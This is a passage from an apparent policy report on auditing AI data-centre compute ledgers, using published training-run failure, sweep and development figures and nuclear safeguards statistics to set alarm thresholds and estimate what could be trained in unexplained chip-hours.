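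These percentages depend on the size of the cluster. Meta's engineers estimate that 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which would leave 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the cluster keep training while the affected part restarted. A verifier therefore can't use the same allowance for lost time at every facility.

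The cluster in Lablup's report is closer in size to the one in the worked case, and it failed more often. Between August and December 2025, 23 runs ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. Per server, that is about three times the rate in Meta's newer job, although operators ended some of the 23 runs themselves. Each abnormal end erased an average of 0.98 hours of work done since the last checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from which training resumes. Reloading a checkpoint and the data took about 33 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when staff did. Some failures at night or at weekends took much longer to fix.

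The verifier can use these figures to test the operator's claim that restarts used 40,000 chip-hours. The main run takes 10.3 days on 128 servers, so it would have about three interruptions at Meta's rate and about nine at the rate in Lablup's report. Three interruptions would use about 4,700 chip-hours if each one wipes out an hour of work and reloading takes half an hour. Nine would use about 40,000 if each one wipes out an hour of work and causes 3.3 hours of downtime.

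The operator is therefore claiming that the run failed often and recovered slowly. That is possible for a scientific team without Meta's automation, but the operator's records should show about nine long stoppages. If the run had spent 96% of its time training, as the large companies' jobs did, restarts would have taken only about 10,500 chip-hours.

A high number of restarts is not suspicious in itself. Wan and colleagues show that ByteDance started training 28 times during a 10-day stretch of a job on 1,000 chips. That stretch was almost the same size and length as the main run here. Some restarts followed faults, and engineers made others deliberately after changing the training code or its settings. Across all the company's training jobs over three months, deliberate restarts made up 17.3% of incidents.

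The operator can also affect how much work a failure destroys, because it chooses how often to save the model. Saving more often takes time, while saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. A standard formula gives the interval that wastes the least time:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Lablup estimates that each save took 18 seconds in the main stage of training. At Lablup's failure rate, a cluster of 128 servers would fail about once every 26 hours, so the best interval between saves would be about 31 minutes, and an average failure would destroy about 15 minutes of work. An operator that saved every four hours would lose about two hours of work per failure and should explain why it saved so rarely. But a long interval doesn't prove bad intent. The developers on Lablup's cluster saved every 2.2 hours in the main stage, three times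 the interval the formula recommends.

### What a real failure leaves behind

A hardware failure usually leaves traces in several systems. NVIDIA's driver records numbered error codes, for example when a chip loses its connection to the server or has a memory error it can't correct. The scheduler records the end of the job and the start of the next one. The storage system records the last checkpoint and the burst of reading when the job reloads it. If a part is broken, there should also be a repair ticket and a replacement with a new serial number.

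The training log provides further evidence because it records the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. A job that resumes from a checkpoint repeats some steps, so its loss curve should cover those steps twice. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps on purpose after changing the code, to check that the two curves match exactly.

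Many real failures leave less evidence than this. Of the 17 hardware-related failures that Lablup classified on its cluster, seven had no driver error code, including cases where a server had become slow or unreachable. At ByteDance, about a tenth of incidents were jobs that stopped making progress without reporting an error. Such a job may write nothing to its log until a timer ends it after 30 or 60 minutes. Finding the cause can take longer, and in one case engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to identify chips that occasionally gave wrong answers.

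A missing error code doesn't show that a failure was invented. The verifier should check whether records controlled by different parties agree. A cloud provider may have the scheduler log and a supplier may have the repair records, while the verifier has the power readings. An operator would find it difficult to alter them all consistently.

Power readings are especially useful because a stopped job draws much less electricity than a running one. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that an H100's power fell from more than 600 watts during training to just over 100 watts while the software saved a checkpoint. If chips keep drawing full power for hours after a reported crash, the operator has to explain what the chips were doing.

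The ledger should list repeated work and waiting separately for the same reason. In the slow-recovery example, the chips would spend about three-quarters of the 40,000 restart hours waiting. The energy estimate for the worked case treats all 40,000 hours as busy, so it would be about 26 MWh too high, a third of the 79 MWh that a second job in the unexplained hours would add.

### Idle chips

The operator reports 110,000 chip-hours as idle or under maintenance, 14.9% of the month's total. On the cluster in Lablup's report, large training sessions were open about 96.6% of the time and used 60 of the 63 servers, so about 8% of the chip-hours fell outside these sessions. The operator in the worked case claims almost twice that share, but it also had to switch between trials and the main run, and people may have needed time to study the results before choosing the final settings.

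The scheduler's record of whether a chip is in use can mislead. Staff on Lablup's cluster kept unreliable servers out of the large jobs by assigning small sessions to them. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and a small session occupied one of them for the whole time it was excluded. The scheduler would list this server as occupied whether or not its chips did any work, but a verifier could check for work with a power meter on the rack.

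Faults tend to recur on the same machines, so the verifier can also compare the idle entry with the repair history. If an operator reports different servers as out of service every day but few repairs on any of them, it would need to explain the pattern.

### Development computing compared with final runs

Hyperparameter sweeps are the largest entry after the main run. At 40% utilisation, their 240,000 chip-hours would provide 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost as much as training the declared model needs. The verifier should therefore ask how much computing developers normally use for trials.

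The published account closest in size to the worked case is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, which describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The main run took 384 chips for 30 days, or 276,480 chip-hours. More than 100 trials took another 115,200 chip-hours, and a restart and debugging after an unexpected problem took 46,080. A table gives 15 days for the first group of trials, but the text gives 20. On the 192 chips listed, the difference would be 23,040 chip-hours.

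The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published two accounts of its OLMo language models. The first, by Morrison and colleagues in 2025, reports that 813 development runs used 459 MWh of electricity and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

The second account, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), covers the newer Olmo 3 models. It reports that development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%. The paper describes the earlier result as about 50% of the total, but the earlier measurements come to about a third, so the increase is larger than the paper suggests. It attributes the increase to newer language models going through at least six stages of training, each with its own trials. For pretraining, the long first stage, development took 69%, which is the better comparison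 for a protein model with one main run.

Computing outside the final training run is higher still when counted across a whole company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes basic research, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never released.

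These estimates are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 total of $5 billion from press reports on investor documents, which included projections for the end of the year. It also had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time. All three percentages are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so shares of FLOP would be less uneven.

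The table compares these projects. Development includes failed runs and debugging where the source reports them.

| Project | Unit | Final runs | Development | Development for each unit of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 account | MWh | 913 | 459 | 0.5 |
| SmolLM3 | Chip-hours | 276,480 | 161,280 | 0.6 |
| Worked case (sweeps and restarts) | Chip-hours | 252,800 | 280,000 | 1.1 |
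| Olmo 3, pretraining only | Chip-hours | 1.28 million | 2.79 million | 2.2 |
| MiniMax | Share of spending | 22.6% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | Chip-hours | 1.49 million | 6.85 million | 4.6 |
| Z.ai | Share of spending | 12.3% | 87.7% | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Share of spending | 9.6% | 90.4% | 9.4 |

The worked case falls within this range, but the range is too wide to make this a strong test. If the operator claimed the same ratio as Olmo 3's pretraining, it could justify about 549,000 chip-hours of development, more than the 484,480 left in the month after the main run. The ratio can also rise for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's research and development spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's.

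Smaller projects vary too, and their papers may mention only part of the work. *DeepLoop* (2026) reports in full on experiments that took about 3,700 chip-hours, but leaves out exploratory work that took about 7,000. All of these examples are language models or methods for building them, so they are only a rough guide to protein science, where a team may have fewer tested recipes to follow.

The computing time for Olmo 3 is also hard to account for in full. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s dedicated to the project. That is about 1.38 million chip-hours. The final runs that led to this model, listed by Morrison and colleagues (2026), took at most 1.22 million. The difference is about 159,000 chip-hours, or 12% of the total, close to the unexplained share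 in the worked case. Other experiments, failures and waiting presumably account for much of it, but the two published accounts don't assign those hours to particular jobs.

### Why most trials can be small

Developers can run a genuine hyperparameter sweep without training the full model many times. They compare settings on small models and apply the results to the large one. By the 6ND formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the tokens, needs a thousandth of the computation. The best value of some settings, such as the learning rate, changes with model size, but developers can estimate the trend from small models of several sizes or adjust the model's design so that the best value stays nearly the same.

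SmolLM3's developers used two kinds of small trial. In one, they trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion, which took less than 1% of the full run's computation. In the other, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half, or roughly 300 chip-hours. According to the playbook, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 also ran some of its trials on a smaller model, which used 0.5 billion parameters on each token instead of Kimi K2's 32 billion.

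Trials can be much smaller than that. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine different sources of training data, used a total of about 700 chip-hours to train 3,072 models with 30 million parameters each. The study then tested its findings on larger models. Ten runs with 4-billion-parameter models took about 17,000 chip-hours, half of the 34,000 reported for its experiments. Preliminary work and failed jobs brought the project's total to an estimated 51,000 chip-hours.

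In the worked case, a trial with 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the main run. At 40% utilisation it takes about 253 chip-hours, so 100 such trials would use 25,300 chip-hours, a tenth of the main run's total. The operator booked more than nine times that. The operator may have run more trials or larger ones, but should be able to say which.

Some large trials are necessary because results from small models don't always carry over. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that makes a small model worse can be ruled out with confidence, but one that helps needs a longer test. Other problems appear only when the whole cluster is running. With 60 servers running, the engineers in Lablup's report found a storage bottleneck that had not shown up in tests on two to four servers. An operator could reasonably run a few short trials of the full protein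 model on all 1,024 chips, but a long series of them would be harder to justify.

### Auditing a sweep

The operator should file a budget before the sweep begins. It should list the settings the trials will compare, the model sizes, the number of tokens the models will process and the chip-hours the whole sweep needs. The operator can amend the budget as results change its plans, but it should do so before it uses the extra hours. Otherwise it could invent trials at the end of the month to account for chip-hours it can't explain.

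For each trial, the operator records the number of parameters, the dataset, the number of tokens, the chips used, and the start and end times. The operator keeps the code, the settings, the loss curve and at least the last checkpoint, even for trials that failed. The record must also show where the trial's starting parameters came from. If one trial continues from another's parameters, the two are parts of one longer training run, and the verifier should add up their computation.

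The verifier can now calculate the FLOP for each trial, add them up and compare the total with the metered hours. Suppose the operator lists 400 trials, each with 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Together they need 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP, so if they took all 240,000 chip-hours, average utilisation was 17%. That is low but not absurd for experiments. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining runs when they convert computation into cost.

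The verifier can time a few of the trials to check whether 17% is right. If they run at 30%, the 400 trials need only about 135,000 chip-hours, and the operator has to account for another 105,000, which is more than the unexplained entry in the ledger.

Finally, the verifier draws some trials at random and re-runs them on trusted hardware. The chance of drawing a trial should be proportional to its chip-hours. In *LinMix*, the ten largest runs among more than 7,000 models took half of the reported computing. If every model had the same chance of selection, a verifier would almost never check one of them.

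Suppose a share *f* of the sweep's chip-hours belongs to false entries, and the verifier draws *k* times. If a rerun always exposes a false entry, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

With 30 draws, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 10% of the sweep, or 24,000 chip-hours. The chance falls to 45% if the operator falsified 2%, but that is only 4,800 chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A training run of that size would be below the MIRI draft's threshold for approval.

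### Whether discarded runs count

Specialists disagree about whether a trial belongs in the total for the final model. Erben and colleagues would count all the computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in a deployed model. This excludes a discarded trial, because its parameters never become part of the model. The exclusion makes sense if the total is meant to indicate what the model can do, since a failed experiment may have taught the developers something but did not train the model.

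Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches as well as recomputation, because leaving the branches out would encourage developers to game the total. They are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. They note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training the model that supplied some of its training material. They also accept that a company can't always assign basic research to a particular model.

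The argument is about how to measure a model against a legal threshold. A facility ledger accounts for chip time, so it has to include discarded runs under either approach. If the verifier left the sweeps out of the worked case, the unexplained entry would rise from 94,480 to 334,480 chip-hours, or 45% of the month's chip-hours, and a hidden job would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary research.

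Casper and colleagues would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. Safety experiments still use chip-hours, so they also need an entry in the ledger.

The ledger should also record what happened to the parameters of each discarded run, because an operator can describe a model as discarded but keep a copy. Listing a training run under "trials" does not make the resulting model less useful to the operator.

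### The November 2026 proposal for audited disclosures

No law yet requires a ledger like this, but two related publications from November 2026 describe something similar for frontier AI companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any attempt to slow AI development would need regular, audited reports on how companies use their chips. Auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the company's claims, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see.

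In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, chip type, time window, person responsible, code and datasets for every research job. The log would also link each job to any jobs it started and to the AI agent, if any, that launched it. These links would help with sweeps, in which a single program can start hundreds of trials. Jobs that run finished models for customers or staff would have their own fields, such as the model and the number of tokens.

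The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects outside the category of work that makes AI more capable, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, but they acknowledge that executives could still lie and staff could hide work from their leaders.

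Their example of a disclosure assigns 64% of computing to research that improves AI capabilities, 19% to serving customers, 7% to idle chips and the rest to smaller categories. Idle chips include spares, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use. The 7% is illustrative, not measured, but it is close to the 8% on Lablup's cluster and about half the share the operator in the worked case reports.

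A narrow-model exemption would need different categories. Dean and Larsen separate research that makes AI more capable from research that doesn't, and concede that the line is hard to define. In the worked case, the main run, the sweeps and a hidden language model could all count as capabilities research, so the verifier would have to use the code and datasets in the log to tell them apart.

Dean and Larsen consider basic logging and auditing too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that auditors using a proposed system with additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In the worked case, 6% would be about 44,000 chip-hours, less than half of the unexplained entry. At 40% utilisation, that would still be enough for 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, six times the MIRI draft's threshold for approval.

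## Deciding when an unexplained gap should raise an alarm

The ledger in the worked case leaves 94,480 chip-hours unexplained, or 12.8% of the month's total. A second job could have used them, but every other entry in the ledger is an estimate, and honest errors in those estimates could also produce a gap. The verifier needs to know how large a gap such errors are likely to cause. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since at least the 1970s, because a plant that processes plutonium can never account for every gram.

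### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the accounting. The operator measures the stock at the start and end of a period and records everything that enters or leaves. The difference between the stock that should be there and the stock it finds is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

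MUF = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then finds 117 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Where a plant handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a MUF of zero. Powders and liquids almost always leave a gap, because each measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The gap can also be negative.

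A compute ledger combines counted and measured quantities. The verifier can count chips and hours as reliably as fuel assemblies, so the metered total has almost no error. The entries it subtracts from that total are less certain because they carry measurement error, as weighed powder does.

Inspectors describe the likely size of an honest gap by its standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 68% of honest gaps fall within one standard error of zero and about 95% within two. Inspectors then set the alarm threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an honest plant sets off the alarm. The IAEA typically sets the rate at about 1% and the threshold at two or three standard errors. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) uses a rate of 5% a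 year and tests only for losses, which puts the threshold at 1.65 standard errors.

A diversion exactly as large as the threshold would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the diversion has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger:

smallest reliably detectable diversion ≈ 3.29 × standard error

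Inspectors compare this figure with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

### A plant too large for its instruments

Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the smallest diversion that could be reliably detected there was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 times the significant quantity. His estimate, cited in Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, assumed the IAEA's expected error of 1% for reprocessing plants and one full stocktaking a year.

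Better instruments would not have closed that gap. Burr and colleagues assume an error of only 0.3% for a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, which gives a standard error of 24 kg and a detectable diversion of about 79 kg (they print 92 kg, but their figures multiply to 79). Inspectors therefore add other measures at plants of this size, such as monitoring the chemical process.

The IAEA expects much larger errors for by-products than for the main process, with errors of 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste. A compute ledger has a similar weakness, because sweeps and failed runs are harder to estimate than the main run.

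### Combining the errors in the ledger

Suppose the verifier's estimates have these standard errors:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Standard error | Standard error in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 252,800 | 10% | 25,280 |
| Sweeps | 240,000 | 15% | 36,000 |
| Restarts after failures | 40,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
| Idle and maintenance | 110,000 | 10% | 11,000 |

If the four errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, and they will partly cancel. The verifier therefore adds their squares and takes the square root:

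√(25,280² + 36,000² + 8,000² + 11,000²) ≈ 46,000 chip-hours

The gap of 94,480 chip-hours is about 2.05 standard errors. An honest operator would have a gap at least that large in about 2% of months. The gap raises an alarm if the false-alarm rate is set at 5%, which puts the threshold at 75,700 chip-hours, but not if it is set at 1%, which puts the threshold at 107,100.

Statistics can't determine which rate is right. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government's number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept.

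At the 5% rate, a diversion has to reach about 151,500 chip-hours for the verifier to catch it 95% of the time. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 60% of the declared run. Whether this is good enough depends on what counts as a significant quantity of computation, and the MIRI draft contains several possible thresholds. A diversion of this size is well below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, but about twice its limit for further training of an existing model and 22 times its threshold for approval.

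To detect 10²³ FLOP reliably, the verifier would need a standard error of about 21,300 chip-hours, less than half the present one. The sweeps are the best place to start, since they contribute 61% of the sum of squared errors. Reducing the errors on the sweeps and the main run to 5% each would lower the combined standard error to 22,100 chip-hours, which is almost enough. Eliminating the error on restarts would lower the present standard error by only about 700 chip-hours, even though restarts have the highest percentage error in the ledger.

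These results are less secure than the nuclear ones. Burr and colleagues can justify the bell curve because a plant's balance combines many separate measurements. The ledger has only four estimated entries, and the percentages in the table are assumed rather than calibrated. An honest developer's gaps may not centre on zero either, because staff are more likely to forget to log a job than to log one that never ran. For example, the published accounts of Olmo 3 left about 12% of the cluster's time unassigned, though nobody suspects a hidden job.

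### When the errors do not cancel

Errors that share a cause tend to be in the same direction. If the verifier overestimates how fast the operator's software runs, it will expect too few hours for the main run, the sweeps and the repeated work after failures. Undeclared recomputation can only add operations, so it also causes a one-sided error, which averaging over more runs would not remove.

In the extreme case, all four errors move together and the verifier has to add the standard errors themselves, which gives about 80,300 chip-hours.

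| | Independent errors | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (chip-hours) | 46,000 | 80,300 |
| Alarm threshold at 5% false alarms | 75,700 | 132,100 |
| Diversion caught 95% of the time | 151,500 | 264,100 |
| The same diversion in FLOP | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| Does a gap of 94,480 raise an alarm? | Yes | No |

The detectable diversion is now larger than the declared run.

A cheating operator can choose its errors instead of waiting for them to line up by chance. The IAEA describes two ways to do this. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the operator removes material, keeps truthful records and relies on measurement uncertainty to cover the loss. In "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors', it removes material but records it as still present. The books then balance, and inspectors can discover the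 loss only by measuring the containers themselves. The IAEA also warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discards and losses that an operator can adjust to produce any MUF it wants if nobody verifies them. In a compute ledger, an operator could adjust the entries for sweeps and restarts in the same way.

If the verifier accepts any ledger entry within one standard error of its own estimate, an operator could keep 80,300 chip-hours out of the gap by overstating all four entries by that much. It could leave almost 75,700 more in the gap without setting off the alarm. The total hidden use would be about 156,000 chip-hours, or 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

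Raising the threshold to 132,100 would protect honest operators whose errors share a cause, but would also let the cheat hide about 212,000 chip-hours. It seems better to keep the lower threshold, treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, and check the large entries separately. But when the verifier states how much hidden work it can rule out, it should add the limits together, as the worst-case energy calculation does.

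### Small gaps that repeat

An operator can also take nuclear material a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Burr and colleagues consider a diversion of 3.3 standard errors, which a yearly test would detect 95% of the time. If the operator takes half in one accounting year and half in the next, each half has a 50% chance of going undetected. Both go undetected 25% of the time, so the chance of detection falls to 75%.

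The remedy is to add up the gaps over several months. Suppose the gap in the worked case were 50,000 chip-hours every month, below the monthly threshold of 75,700. After three months the total would be 150,000. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of months. It would be about 79,700 after three months, which gives a threshold of 131,200, so the total would raise an alarm in the third month.

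The same sum can raise a false alarm about an honest operator if an error recurs every month. The IAEA calls this a systematic error and notes that repeating the measurement does not reduce it. If the verifier underestimates the expected chip-hours by 50,000 each month because it has misjudged the operator's software, the gaps will add up just as they would in a diversion. Timing the code again would help distinguish such an error from a diversion.

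Testing every month with a 5% false-alarm rate per test gives an honest operator a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Keeping the yearly rate at 5% would require a monthly threshold of about 121,100 chip-hours, and the gap in the worked case would not raise an alarm at that threshold.

Burr and colleagues favour a cumulative test known as Page's test, which keeps a running score:

new score = old score + gap / standard error − 0.5

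If the result is negative, the score returns to zero. Subtracting 0.5 each month stops an honest operator's random errors from building up. With the alarm set at a score of about 3.7, an honest operator tested monthly would trigger a false alarm about once every 20 years. If the score starts at zero, the gap in the worked case raises it to 1.55, which is too low for an alarm. A second month with the same gap would raise it to 3.10, and a third would raise it to 4.65, which is above the alarm level.

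Detection improves only modestly. For the diversion split across two accounting years, Page's test raises the chance of detection from 75% to 79%, and combining it with a yearly test raises it to about 88%. Closing the books more often helps detect a sudden loss but not a slow diversion. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* acknowledges that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest.

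A data centre can check its records against measurements more easily than a plutonium plant can. Lyman estimates that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Chips and meters can report continuously. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that measures the current flowing to a chip and raises an alarm only if three of five consecutive readings look wrong. The monitor detected all 188 test episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised no false alarms during a day of declared language-model work.

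Frequent data help only if someone acts on them. Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant had what its operator called fully operational near-real-time accounting when a pipe began to leak. According to Lyman, about eight months passed before anyone noticed the loss, and the leaked solution contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

A regulator might prefer something simpler, such as investigating any gap above 10% of the month's chip-hours. The amount of computation this allows depends on the size of the facility:

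| H100 chips | Chip-hours in 30 days | 10% of chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 46,080 | 4,608 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| 1,024 | 737,280 | 73,728 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 7.2 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

At the small facility, the rule would trigger investigations over amounts of computation that the MIRI draft lets anyone use without permission. At the largest facility, an operator could use ten times the draft's limit for a training run without triggering an investigation.

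To detect 10²⁴ FLOP reliably at the largest facility, the verifier would need to notice about 702,000 missing chip-hours, 1% of the total. That requires a standard error of 0.3%, compared with 6% in the worked case. Inspectors at Rokkasho faced the same difficulty, since the 8 kg they needed to detect was only about 0.1% of the plutonium passing through the plant each year.

A verifier could divide the facility into sections and balance each separately. The IAEA recommends basing the size of each accounting area on how accurately inspectors can close its balance. A job confined to one section of 1,000 chips would then leave a gap that is a much larger share of the total being checked. But an operator could take a little computing time from every section, and Burr and colleagues find that a test on the overall total works best against widespread losses. The verifier would therefore need both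 tests, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

### What false alarms cost

Most alarms will be false if most operators are honest. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 facilities, ten of which are hiding a detectable job. If its test catches 95% of these jobs and wrongly flags 5% of honest facilities, it would flag nine or ten of the cheats and about 50 honest facilities, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

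Resolving an alarm can be expensive, as it was at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Lyman reports that the plant's unexplained gap had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, after powder built up inside the equipment. The operator's instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, which was more than the significant quantity. The IAEA could not rule out a diversion and asked the operator to cut open the equipment. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent about $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

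After an alarm, an AI laboratory would lose computing time and might have to reveal code or data. If the verifier stopped the cluster in the worked case for a week, the operator would lose 172,000 chip-hours, almost twice the unexplained gap. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which would put the loss at about $344,000, excluding staff time and delays.

To reduce false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier base its assumed utilisation on the best that engineers achieve in practice, instead of a large overestimate. The verifier could also help operators reach that level, possibly for a fee, since operators would save money on chips and electricity.

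Lyman argues the opposite for nuclear plants. He says inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions of nuclear material, just as people have accepted more false alarms in airport security since the attacks of September 2001. His argument is stronger if an alarm leads only to a question than if it stops the plant.

### Graded responses

Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous findings in increasingly severe steps. It first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remain, it concentrates its checks on the suspicious facility, then asks for more intrusive access, including to the code. In extreme cases, it could demand a pause while it investigates.

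For the worked case, a verifier might set the early steps like this:

| Gap | Chip-hours | Chance in an honest month | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 standard errors | 75,700 | 5% | Written question |
| 2 standard errors | 92,100 | 2.3% | Request for job logs, repair records and sweep budgets |
| 3 standard errors | 138,100 | 0.1% | Inspection |

The percentages assume independent errors. The gap of 94,480 would justify a request for documents, which takes an honest operator with good records very little effort to answer. An unsatisfactory answer or a cumulative alarm could also lead to an inspection.

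Suppose the operator replies that staff forgot to log 30,000 chip-hours of failed launches. The gap would fall to 64,480 chip-hours, or 1.4 standard errors, and the alarm would clear. But the verifier should check those launches against records that the operator doesn't control, because a cheating operator would also submit a late entry that clears the alarm.

If documents don't explain the gap, inspectors need a right to enter the site. When the IAEA finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can carry out a special inspection after consulting the state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stronger power for data centres, modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, which lets member states request surprise inspections if they suspect a violation.

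Graded responses can also give a cheater time. Lyman reports that the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations left some of them open for years or decades. A hidden training job could finish within weeks, so each step of the response needs a short deadline after which the next begins automatically. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many small gaps that each fall short of proof.

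## What could be trained inside the gap

An H100 running at 40% utilisation does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the 94,480 unexplained chip-hours in the worked case could have supplied 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP to a second job.

### From chip-hours to a model

The formula 6ND allows many combinations of model size and dataset size for the same computation. An older rule of thumb, from Google DeepMind's work on its 2022 language model Chinchilla, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², and

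N = √(1.35 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 33 billion parameters

The unexplained hours would be enough to train a model of that size on about 670 billion tokens. If the declared sweeps were also fictitious, the operator would have 334,480 chip-hours, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a 63-billion-parameter model on about 1.3 trillion tokens.

Developers now tend to train smaller models for longer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are trained up to 100 times past the point the Chinchilla rule recommends. A hidden job could do the same. With 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, it could train a 3-billion-parameter model on 7.5 trillion tokens, about two-thirds as many as SmolLM3 was trained on.

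The table compares both amounts with limits in proposed agreements and with models whose computation is public. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists the figures for the three older models, and Scher and colleagues give those for the two from 2025.

| Limit or model | FLOP | Unexplained hours | Unexplained hours plus sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval needed | 10²² | 13 times | 48 times |
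| MIRI draft, post-training limit | 10²³ | 1.3 times | 4.8 times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43% | 1.5 times |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 23% | 83% |
| MIRI draft, training limit | 10²⁴ | 13% | 48% |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 10% |
| Highest limit in eight proposals | 10²⁷ | 0.01% | 0.05% |

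A gap of this size is therefore serious under the MIRI draft and negligible under the most permissive proposals.

### How the gap grows with the exempt run

The worked example is a modest training run. If the verifier's percentage errors stay the same, the unexplained computation grows in proportion to the total for the main run and all the computation recorded alongside it.

| Declared run (FLOP) | Chip-hours in the campaign | Unexplained 12.8% (FLOP) | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
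|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²² | 74,000 | 1.35 × 10²² | 11 billion |
| 3.6 × 10²³ | 737,000 | 1.35 × 10²³ | 33 billion |
| 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 million | 1.35 × 10²⁴ | 106 billion |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 74 million | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | 335 billion |

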